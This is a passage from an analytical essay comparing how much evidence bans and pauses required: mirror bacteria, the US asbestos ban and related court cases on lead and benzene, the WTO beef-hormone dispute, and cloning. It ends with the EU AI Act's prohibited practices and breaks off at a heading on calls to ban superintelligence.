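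As with the polyoma experiments on mice, researchers could study part of the danger without creating the thing they fear. But Adamala and colleagues did not specify what results would be compelling evidence of safety. The National Academies panel on human cloning had been much clearer about what would justify reconsidering a ban. A strong immune response to a few mirror molecules would weaken the case for a ban on mirror bacteria, but might not be enough to lift it, since the bacteria could still harm untested species.

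Zhu's other objection was that broad restrictions would harm useful research. Dozens of mirror molecules are already drug candidates for cancer, infections and other diseases. The 2024 proposal exempts this work, and Sebastian Oehm, one of its signatories, co-founded a company that develops mirror proteins. Zhu also compared early limits to banning molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. Biologists paused some cloning in 1974, but this did not prevent it from later producing insulin. His objection applies better to a ban on whole areas of mirror chemistry, which the signatories did not propose.

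### Meetings, recommendations and rules

In February 2025, participants at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". About 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris that June. Many thought self-regulation was not enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Meetings followed in Manchester and Washington that autumn, and organizers planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026.

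The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). A separate National Academies committee, which included Adamala, used a mirror microorganism as one of eight case studies in *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026). The National Science Foundation, which had funded the mirror-cell project in 2019, also funded the committee's study.

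UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but its advice doesn't bind governments. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear "red lines", according to United Nations University. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In February 2026 Ireland found no sign of a moratorium. This disappointed Fady, who wanted scientific bodies to start with a narrow one on work aimed directly at mirror life.

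Two binding rules already apply. The Biological Weapons Convention covers mirror bacteria made as weapons, but not those made for research or medicine. Some experts have suggested using the Convention to ban mirror cells outright. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but a private laboratory without federal grants could still legally try. Later that month, Kalra and colleagues still urged the United States to begin work on legislation and treaties, and to involve China from the start.

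### Why agreement came easily

Even Zhu thinks it should be uncontroversial to prohibit organisms that could endanger people or the environment, and he has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary commitment not to make them. The signatories knew of nobody actively building a mirror bacterium, and Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small field had agreed not to. Those who stopped gave up little, since a mirror bacterium was a distant ambition rather than a product or a treatment. Oehm finds this debate easier than most because the useful things and the dangerous thing are different: "Mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous." In flu research, the useful and the dangerous were harder to separate.

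The proposed ban would also stop research well before a mirror bacterium exists. Oehm argues against drawing the line just short of disaster, because crossing it even slightly would then put the world at risk. An earlier line leaves more room for mistakes but forbids more useful work.

Scientists disagree about whether to allow a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure in which cells assemble proteins. Fady would prefer that nobody make one, though he could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put it into a cell. Zhu, whose group has been trying to make a simplified version since 2016, expects it to speed up drug discovery. A ban on mirror ribosomes would end that project, which could continue under a ban limited to mirror bacteria.

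## Asbestos and hormone-treated beef: bans that judges found unsupported

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, had been killing people for decades when the United States tried to ban it in 1989. Workers who breathe its dust can get lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. A court threw out most of the ban because the law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show much more than that asbestos was dangerous.

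### What EPA had to prove

EPA issued the asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). The agency needed a reasonable basis to conclude that asbestos posed an "unreasonable risk", and it then had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". If anyone sued, judges had to set the rule aside unless "substantial evidence" in the agency's records supported it.

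Substantial evidence is a lower standard than it sounds. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Jerry Smith (1991) defined it as evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, even if the weight of the evidence favours the opposite conclusion. It is still stricter than the "arbitrary and capricious" test that courts apply to most US regulations. EPA had worked on the rule for ten years and reviewed more than 100 studies. The court accepted its main scientific judgments, including its decision to treat all types of asbestos fibre as similarly dangerous, but objected to what the agency had not studied.

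The first gap in EPA's case was that it had not evaluated milder rules. TSCA listed the agency's options from an outright ban down through limits on particular uses to warning labels and record-keeping. Smith held that EPA had to begin with the least burdensome option and work out the costs and benefits of each before it could choose a ban. EPA had compared only two situations, one with no new regulation and one with no asbestos manufacture. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. EPA saw little point in studying milder rules because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk, but Smith answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

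Manufacturers claimed that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from brakes by up to 90%. If they were right, those controls could have achieved most of the benefit that EPA attributed to banning asbestos brakes.

The second gap was that EPA declined to evaluate the harm substitutes might do, even when they were known carcinogens, because it did not want to delay action on a proven danger. Smith replied that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, in a study EPA itself had commissioned, doubted that safe replacements would soon be available for cars whose brakes had been designed to use asbestos. If the new brakes worked less well, road deaths could outnumber the cancers avoided.

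The most likely substitute for asbestos water pipe was PVC, a plastic made from a chemical that causes cancer. Judge Smith compared EPA's estimate elsewhere that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year with its estimate that the pipe ban would save about three lives in 13 years. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the first estimate covered all PVC production and not just the extra pipe. But EPA conceded that making either kind of pipe might carry a similar individual cancer risk, and it had no analysis to show that the switch would help. The court did not expect EPA to test every possible substitute, only to respond when someone produced credible evidence that a likely one was dangerous.

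### The cost of each life saved

EPA estimated that the whole ban would save 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $4 million per life. That average concealed very large differences between products:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
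| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA expected to prevent, at a comparatively low cost per life. Including them made the rest of the ban look more cost-effective than it was. Banning coatings, pipe and shingles would fail a cost-benefit test even if each life saved were valued at about $9 million, as US agencies have done more recently.

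These figures are doubtful. EPA counted only the lives saved through 2000, although asbestos diseases take decades to appear. It called lives saved after that "unquantified benefits" and used them to defend the most expensive parts of the ban. Smith refused to let a large unknown justify almost any cost, and told EPA to count over a longer period. That would probably have raised the number of lives saved. But he also wanted EPA to discount each death from the time of illness rather than exposure. At 3% a year, a death 30 years away counts as about 0.4 of a death today. The two corrections work in opposite directions, so the true cost per life could have been higher or lower than the table shows.

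EPA also added new estimates, based on exposures in similar jobs, after its hearings had closed, so nobody outside the agency had a chance to challenge them. These estimates raised the expected benefits of the ban by more than a third and accounted for almost 80% of the benefits for gaskets.

### Rigour or an impossible burden?

On one reading, the court simply required EPA to weigh costs against benefits. Money spent on replacing shingles can't prevent deaths elsewhere. This was not the only such case. Nakayama (1992) cites a judge's complaint that $7.6 million and 150 staff-years of work had gone into preventing one cancer death every 13 years. Smith called EPA's work on brakes its most impressive, and suggested that a ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles might have survived if the agency had properly considered the alternatives.

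EPA never took up that suggestion. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency did not try again after 1991 to use this power to ban a chemical already on the market, and officials, campaigners and members of Congress argued for decades about why. Some agency staff and environmental groups blamed the requirement to weigh costs and benefits, which they thought the court had made impossible to meet. As they read the ruling, an agency would have to do a separate calculation for every product and every milder option, and a manufacturer could add to the work by producing evidence about one more substitute. They also read it to mean that any doubt about whether milder rules would be enough counted against the ban.

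Both readings are partly right. The phrase "least burdensome" required some comparison of options, and EPA had little defence for its figures on pipe and shingles. But the statute did not require the agency to calculate the effects of every option on the list, and the court struck down the ban on brakes, which would have saved most of the lives, along with the ban on shingles. It left in place only the bans on new uses and on products that companies had stopped making by July 1989.

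The practical damage was smaller than it might have been. American asbestos use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 1,000 a year by the mid-2010s, partly because manufacturers feared lawsuits. They would have much less reason to fear lawsuits over a chemical whose victims are harder to identify.

### Lead in petrol and benzene at work

Congress had already written a less demanding law, the Clean Air Act. It let EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, the phrase at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps. Lead was a known poison, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and nobody could say how much illness came from car exhaust. EPA's case rested partly on a hypothesis that city children swallowed dust containing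 lead from exhaust.

A panel of three judges struck the rule down in January 1975. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), they required EPA to establish that cars added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

Fourteen months later the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that something can endanger people before it harms them, so EPA could act on a significant risk. The D.C. Circuit said that regulation under a precautionary statute should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". EPA could combine suggestive but inconclusive studies and treat a small chance of a great harm as seriously as a larger chance of a lesser one. This is close to multiplying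 probability by loss, though Wright did not ask EPA for figures.

Later evidence supported EPA. A national health survey found that average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners added less lead to gasoline.

The Supreme Court was more demanding in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the Benzene case. Benzene causes leukaemia, and in 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for it in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had no estimate of how many workers would die at the old limit. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

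Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, pointed out that the law called for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make work safe, and that safe does not mean free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to show first that the existing limit left a "significant risk". Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left the agency to judge the risks between those two. OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

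OSHA did the calculation and issued the same limit again in 1987. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the risk in Stevens's second example. The original rule had been justified, but OSHA had not shown that it was, and workers spent nine more years under the old limit.

| Ruling | Decisive words in the law | What the agency had to show | Result |
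|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, 1976 | "will endanger" | A significant risk, even on suggestive evidence | Rule upheld |
| Benzene, 1980 | "reasonably necessary or appropriate" | A significant risk, more likely than not, at the existing limit | Rule struck down |
| Asbestos, 1991 | "least burdensome requirements" | An unreasonable risk that no milder rule would adequately reduce | Most of the ban struck down |

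The wording explains much, but not all, of the difference. The judges in the lead case drew opposite conclusions from the same two words, and four justices dissented in the Benzene case. A commentary in Environmental Law Reporter interpreted the close vote on lead as a sign of how hard judges found it to review predictions, even under a law written with predictions in mind.

Courts still take the lenient approach where a law's wording supports it. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's decision to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous under a pollution cleanup law. Jaffe (2026) traces the reasoning back to the lead case in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*. The law covers substances that "may present substantial danger", and Williams Mullen's *EPA’s PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation Survives Challenge* reports that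 the court refused to read this as requiring certainty.

### A new law and a second asbestos ban

Congress amended TSCA in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome". EPA now decides, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If the chemical does, the agency must regulate it strictly enough to remove that risk. EPA considers costs and substitutes only when choosing how to regulate. Congress kept the substantial evidence test.

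In March 2024 EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, with deadlines ranging from months to years. Companies used it mainly in equipment for making chlorine, in gaskets and in some brakes. In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA told the court that it planned to rewrite the rule, but it dropped the plan in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). A year later it was defending the ban before the Fifth Circuit, the court that had rejected the first one. The campaign group ADAO (2026) quotes the government's lawyer as saying that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical.

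On 19 November 2026, Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, dismissed every challenge to the EPA's current asbestos ban because none of the challengers had shown that they had a right to sue. Industry groups thought the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups thought it too weak. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the industry groups had not proved which companies belonged to them, and the steelworkers' union had not named a single exposed worker. A firefighters' union cited data showing twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the court considered its claim of increased risk too speculative. The ban remains in force, although no court has decided whether the evidence for it is good enough.

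It might not have survived that test. On 15 September 2026 the same court, with a different panel, struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed workers. Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that EPA had prohibited 40 of the 53 uses it examined. The agency had first assessed the uses one by one and found an unreasonable risk in 47, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. But it later based the rule on a single finding about the chemical as a whole, and assumed that workers wore no protective equipment. The court wanted a finding for each use and evidence for the assumption.

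Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to affect the whole TSCA programme. Congress no longer requires EPA to find the least burdensome option, but EPA must still link the danger to each use it bans. Judges can also apply the substantial-evidence test to an agency that regulates too little. In *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, as summarized by Environmental Law Reporter, they found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some exposures to the flame retardant decaBDE unregulated.

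### Asbestos and beef at the World Trade Organization

Canada, which mined asbestos, had filed a brief in the 1991 US case. It later complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about a French asbestos ban, arguing that controlled use would be enough. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that argument in 2001. It held that France was free to choose a level of protection that halted the risk altogether, and controlled use would have left some of it. EPA had lost largely because it had not shown that milder rules would fail to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, whereas France could decide for itself that no remaining risk was acceptable.

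Three years earlier, the European Community had lost a case over hormone-treated beef. Many American and Canadian farmers give cattle hormones to speed their growth. The Community banned the use of six of these hormones for growth, and from 1989 it also banned imports of meat from treated animals. The WTO's agreement on food safety allows a country to set stricter standards than the international ones, but only if it bases them on a risk assessment.

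The Appellate Body's January 1998 ruling gave governments wide latitude in what a risk assessment could contain. The risk did not have to reach a minimum size or be expressed as a number. A government could rely on a minority of qualified scientists and consider the risk that farmers would misuse the hormones. The countries challenging the ban had to make the initial case against it.

The ban still failed because the Community's evidence didn't address the specific risk. Its studies showed that some of these hormones could cause cancer, but didn't examine the residues in meat from cattle treated to promote growth. The Community also hadn't assessed the danger from misuse, and it had almost no evidence on one of the six hormones.

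George Lucier, one of the scientists advising the WTO, gave the most specific figure. He said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that perhaps one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. Among the roughly 190 million women then living in the Community, that would mean about 190 cases over their lifetimes. The Appellate Body found the estimate insufficient because it was one expert's opinion, unsupported by any study of residues, and not because the risk was too small.

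### Provisional measures

The food safety agreement has a separate rule for cases where the evidence is insufficient. A government may adopt a measure provisionally if it:

1. has too little scientific evidence for a proper risk assessment;
2. relies on the relevant information that is available;
3. seeks the further information that it needs;
4. reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

In a later dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the WTO distinguished insufficient evidence from uncertainty. If scientists have studied a question thoroughly and still disagree, a government has to do a risk assessment and can't use the provisional rule.

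In 1998 the Community had invoked the precautionary principle rather than this rule, because it did not regard its ban as provisional. The Appellate Body replied that the agreement already reflected the principle, particularly in the rule on provisional measures, and that the principle did not remove the need for a risk assessment.

The European Community kept the ban and commissioned 17 studies. Its scientific advisers concluded that one of the hormones, oestradiol, could both start tumours and make them grow, but they had too little information to judge the other five. In 2003 the Community made the ban on oestradiol permanent and the ban on the others provisional. These restrictions fit the evidence better than the original ban had, though the international experts who advise on food standards still considered the residues safe when farmers used the hormones correctly.

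The WTO had authorized the United States to put extra duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on a further C$11.3 million. Europe argued that its new law should end these penalties. In 2008 the Appellate Body found that the panel hearing the case had chosen two experts who were too close to the international assessment under dispute, but it did not decide whether the new ban complied with WTO rules. Europe and the United States settled the following year. Europe admitted more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States reduced its duties.

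An American court can cancel a regulation, but the WTO can only authorize the countries that won the case to retaliate, usually with tariffs. Europe could therefore go on banning the hormones after losing, as long as it accepted the tariffs. The provisional ban on the other five hormones had no expiry date and outlasted the dispute.

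## What the cases share and where they differ

Judges struck down most of the US ban on asbestos, which had killed people for decades, while Europe's ban on human cloning still stands although nobody is known to have cloned a person. Such contrasts are easier to explain with the cases side by side. These are the answers to the five questions, as matters stood when each decision or proposal was made:

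| Case | Evidence at the time | Standard of proof | Who had to prove their case | Cost of stopping | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Field trials; advisers' judgement | None set | Those who wanted to keep them | Low; nuclear forces remained | Nothing set |
| Lead in petrol, 1973 | Known poison; unclear how much came from cars | Significant risk | EPA | Dearer refining | Nothing set |
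| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Parts of a mechanism; expert worry | Potential risk | Those who wanted to proceed | Low; a few kinds of experiment | Better knowledge of the hazard, or containment |
| CFC sprays, 1978 | Mechanism and model | Reasonable forecast of harm | Regulators | Low; easy substitutes | Nothing set |
| CFC phase-out, 1987–1992 | Models, then measured losses | Negotiated | Regulators, later CFC users | High, then falling | Regular reviews; essential uses exempt |
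| US asbestos ban, 1989 | Many deaths | Substantial evidence, including on milder rules | EPA | $450–800 million; risky substitutes | A court struck most of it down |
| European beef hormone ban, 1989 | Studies of the hormones, not of residues in meat | Risk assessment | Challengers first, then Europe | Lost imports; trade penalties | Nothing set |
| Human cloning, US proposals, 1997–2002 | Animal experiments | As safe as fertility treatment | Those who wanted to clone | Very low | Safety data and public debate |
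| Human cloning, European protocol, 1998 | Moral agreement | Not applicable | Not applicable | Very low | Nothing set |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Altered viruses spread between ferrets | None set | Unclear | Low; one year | Nothing specific |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Laboratory accidents; ferret experiments | No set level of risk | Disputed | 18 projects, seven soon exempt | A new review policy |
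| Heritable editing, proposed pause, 2019 | Untested effects | Evidence of safety | Those who wanted to proceed | Low; about five years | A date, then national decisions |
| Mirror bacteria, proposed ban, 2024 | Mechanism inferred from single molecules | Danger that experts cannot rule out | Those who wanted to make them | Very low | "Compelling evidence" of safety, undefined |
| Gain-of-function funding ban, 2026 | Accidents; disputed risk estimates | "Substantial risk", undefined | Mainly researchers | No official estimate | Nothing set; reviews every four years |

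### Kinds of evidence

Most decisions drew on several kinds of evidence. This is how the cases sort by the kind that seems to have carried the most weight:

| Kind of evidence | Enough for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm | The complete CFC phase-out | Most of the US asbestos ban |
| Tests on animals or other stand-ins | State bans on cloning; the bird flu pause | The beef hormone ban at the WTO |
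| Known mechanism with a model | A permanent ban on most CFC sprays; a 50% cut in other uses | A complete CFC phase-out in 1987 |
| Near misses | The 2014 funding pause | Keeping that pause after 2017 |
| Expert judgement | The recombinant DNA pause; giving up biological weapons | A global pause in heritable editing |
| Moral agreement | The European cloning ban | A UN cloning treaty |

Pauses generally needed less evidence than bans on products in wide use. The permanent bans show no such pattern among themselves. Only the complete CFC phase-out came after scientists had measured the damage and traced its cause. Nixon's advisers gave up biological weapons mainly because they doubted the weapons were useful.

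Tests on stand-ins, such as animals in place of people, are most persuasive when the results are so bad that differences between the stand-in and the real thing hardly matter. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues against cloning, reports that as of 2010 only 1 to 3% of transferred cloned animal embryos led to live births. Commercial cattle cloners did better, but their results were still far from acceptable for people. The beef dispute was about small doses, so studies of the hormones themselves could not settle whether traces in meat were dangerous.

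Near misses are harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that opponents of nuclear power often cite the Fukushima disaster, and that opponents of trials that deliberately infect volunteers cite the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left men's syphilis untreated. Such events may create opposition, or may just give existing opponents a memorable example. Similarly, critics had objected to the bird flu experiments for years before the 2014 accidents at the CDC, which may have given them a chance to press their case rather than a new reason to object.

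### Did stronger evidence lead to stricter bans?

The strength of the evidence explains changes within a dispute better than differences between disputes. Governments tightened the limits on CFCs as measurements accumulated, and the US government stopped pursuing further rules in the early 1980s, when estimates of ozone loss were falling. But most of the asbestos ban was overturned even though asbestos had the strongest evidence of harm in the table, while the limits on lead in petrol survived on suggestive studies because the law required less proof from EPA. The strength of the evidence also does little to explain why the gain-of-function rules went from a pause to a ban in 12 years, since there was no agreed estimate of the risk.

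Evidence seems to have had the most effect where people had decided in advance how to respond to it. Flu research had nothing like the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews, so new findings mostly gave each side more to argue about.

### The cost of stopping

The FDA's decision on CFCs is the best test of whether it matters how much people must give up under a ban, because the agency banned sprays but not refrigerants on the same evidence. Having little to give up also helps to explain the outcome for biological weapons and the easy agreement on mirror bacteria.

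Several cases count against the idea that governments ban a technology or line of research when they would lose little by giving it up. Congress never passed a federal ban on cloning babies, although hardly anyone wanted to do it. Governments did not adopt the proposed pause in heritable genome editing, although it would have delayed few treatments. Europe kept its beef hormone ban through years of American trade penalties. The United States banned funding for some pathogen research without publishing an estimate of what the country would lose.

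AI Impacts, a research group, found larger apparent exceptions. It estimates that cooling the planet artificially could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even research. It also estimates that safety oversight made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build in the United States. But the group doubts that these cases prove much about whether people can resist a tempting technology, because it is unclear who could have captured the benefits. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier, for example, may save thousands of lives without earning its maker much more money. Society's total loss from a ban may therefore matter less than the losses to people who are able to resist it.

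Whether a product is already on sale helps to reconcile two claims about which way governments tend to err. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* points out that the costs of prevention are usually visible, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later, which favours inaction. AI Impacts argues that people blame regulators who approve something harmful but rarely credit those who approve something useful, which favours prohibition. The agency's point fits products already on sale, such as asbestos, whose makers knew what they stood to lose. AI Impacts' point fits products that nobody sells yet, because the people who would have benefited don't know who they are.

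The loss from giving up a technology also depends partly on the restriction itself. Limits on CFCs created a market for substitutes, which made the chemicals easier to give up. Limits on nuclear power instead held back the restricted technology, because companies that built fewer plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. In climate engineering, opponents cite the lack of evidence on safety as a reason to stop the experiments that might provide it. Giving up a technology can seem like a small loss because a restriction kept it from being developed.

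The legal scholar Matthijs Maas raises a further objection in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), arguing that people tend to assume an abandoned technology would never have worked, even when governments gave it up because of risks, moral concerns or treaty commitments. He may be right, since officials saw little value in American biological weapons even though field trials suggested they could work. The objection is weaker for CFC sprays, because anyone could buy the substitutes and compare them.

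### What exactly is forbidden?

A precise definition makes a ban easier to obey, but it doesn't explain which bans get adopted. Asbestos and cloned babies are both easy to identify, yet a court struck down most of the US asbestos ban and the UN never agreed on a cloning treaty. Governments did adopt the Biological Weapons Convention, which depends on an agent's purpose, and the US government adopted its 2026 funding ban without saying how large a "substantial risk" is. After adoption, the vague wording made violations hard to prove or left researchers unsure what they could do.

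A precisely worded law can also become obsolete. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes a comparison, led by Bernard Lo, of cloning laws and recommendations. Lo and his co-authors found that narrow policies could not keep up with new techniques. They recommended a ban on putting into a womb anything that could develop into a near-exact genetic copy of a person, however scientists had made it.

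This approach suits human cloning, where people know what they are trying to produce, but not flu research, where results are harder to foresee. The recombinant DNA pause could rely on a list of forbidden combinations because it only had to last months, too short a time for new techniques to make the list outdated.

### Consensus and physical control

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer puts more weight on two other conditions: agreement about what the rules should achieve and something physical to control.

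In his view, the 1974 pause worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions. Heritable editing involved more people, more money and harder ethical disputes, so calls for a pause divided scientists. He also attributes the failure to agree on international cloning rules to ethical disagreement.

These cases suggest that people often agree on restrictions because the restrictions require little of them. Biologists could agree in 1974 partly because the pause covered only a few experiments, and they agreed about mirror bacteria partly because nobody needed them. Cloning is a stronger counterexample. The dispute that blocked the treaty was ethical, as Vermeer says, but it was about research cloning, and a treaty limited to cloning babies would not have had to resolve it. Ethical agreement can also support a ban on its own, as it did in the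 European protocol.

His argument about physical control is harder to assess from the table, because every case in it involves a substance or an organism. Encryption is neither, and controlling it raised a difficulty that those cases don't show. For about two decades the US government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but that determined users got it anyway. The controls also cost American software companies sales and left weaker encryption in some standards, which caused security problems long after the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

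### Was a needless ban a mistake?

A ban can be a good decision even if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose a ban is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 2%, and the best estimate is 5%. The ban is then justified, but in 19 out of 20 such cases the harm would never have happened, and people will say afterwards that the ban was needless.

The fairer test is whether decision-makers used the knowledge available at the time. The pause on recombinant DNA research passes this test, but the strict rules that followed do less well because the scientists who wrote them had not properly consulted experts on infection.

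Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for needless precautions more widely. They collected 88 cases that critics had called overreactions, and counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Four qualified:

- a US warning label on the sweetener saccharin;
- US reluctance to approve irradiated food;
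- the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu;
- a 1971 US decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

Only the decisions on saccharin and irradiation restricted a product. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, and regulators could not have known that the mechanism would prove irrelevant to people. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Hansen and Tickner think both decisions were reasonable at the time.

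They are also fairly forgiving of the decision to vaccinate against swine flu, since a new strain had appeared and experts expected an epidemic. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and the committee hardly discussed the idea. Small studies in volunteers and monkeys then suggested that the virus was mild. The government went on to vaccinate 40 million people before suspending the campaign over a rare nerve disease. The original decision was defensible, but continuing as planned became harder to defend as the evidence changed.

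The count of four false alarms is probably too low. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objects that the study labelled many uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The study also left 32 of the 88 cases undecided, so the number of false alarms could eventually rise to as many as 36. Because it is hard to be nearly certain that something is harmless, a strict definition of a false alarm puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a ban was needless.

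Hansen and Tickner take the scarcity of false alarms as a reason to worry less about precaution. But even if there were only four, that could also mean that governments usually wait for strong evidence, and so miss real dangers they could have reduced cheaply.

### What the sample leaves out

The table can't show how often a given kind of evidence leads to a ban, because it includes only cases where somebody tried to stop something. Other collections are also selective, in different ways. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. The European Environment Agency collected hazards that governments were slow to act on, including CFCs and asbestos, which drew its first clear warning in 1898. Yet the United States banned most CFC sprays within four years of the 1974 warning, so the same chemicals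 can serve as an example of early action or of delay. To estimate how often warnings lead to bans, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which would be heeded.

Technologies that were quietly abandoned are even harder to count. Maas's examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but according to Vermeer only ten have ever acquired them. Maas suspects that many other decisions to hold back left no public record. If so, restraint is more common than the famous bans suggest. But many of the abandoned projects ended because of cost or political infighting rather than evidence of danger. In England, inventors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because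 they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

Even good records may not show why a ban happened. The government later released the minutes on Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, so historians can compare his public reasons with his advisers' private ones. For the gain-of-function funding ban of 2026, they still have to rely mostly on the reasons officials chose to publish.

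## Evidence tests in AI laws, bills and calls for a ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans eight kinds of artificial intelligence practice. The bans, which have applied since February 2025, restrict what people do with AI rather than how capable it may become. Campaigners and some legislators now want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most domains, before anyone has built it.

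### What the European Union forbids

The Act's preamble gives reasons for the prohibitions:

| Forbidden practice | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Significant harm; loss of free choice |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Significant harm |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly | Dignity; discrimination |
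| Predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality | Presumption of innocence |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Privacy; mass surveillance |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Doubtful science; unequal power |
| Using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation | Privacy; discrimination |
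| Live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Constant surveillance; biased errors |

Most of these grounds are moral, like those of the European protocol on cloning, so more accurate software would not remove them. Emotion recognition is a partial exception, because lawmakers doubted that software could read feelings reliably when people express them differently across cultures and situations. Better evidence could settle that doubt, but workers and pupils would still find it hard to refuse the software.

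How much regulators must prove depends on the practice. They have to show that manipulation caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to before they can punish it, but for the collection of facial images they only have to show that a company did it. The burden of proof is on the police when they want to use live facial recognition, for instance to find a kidnapped child. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority, who must see "objective evidence or clear indications" that the search is necessary.

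The bans have no end date. The European Commission must review the list every year, but only new legislation can change it. The Act doesn't limit how capable a model can be. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks but don't need approval before release.

### Calls to ban superintelligence

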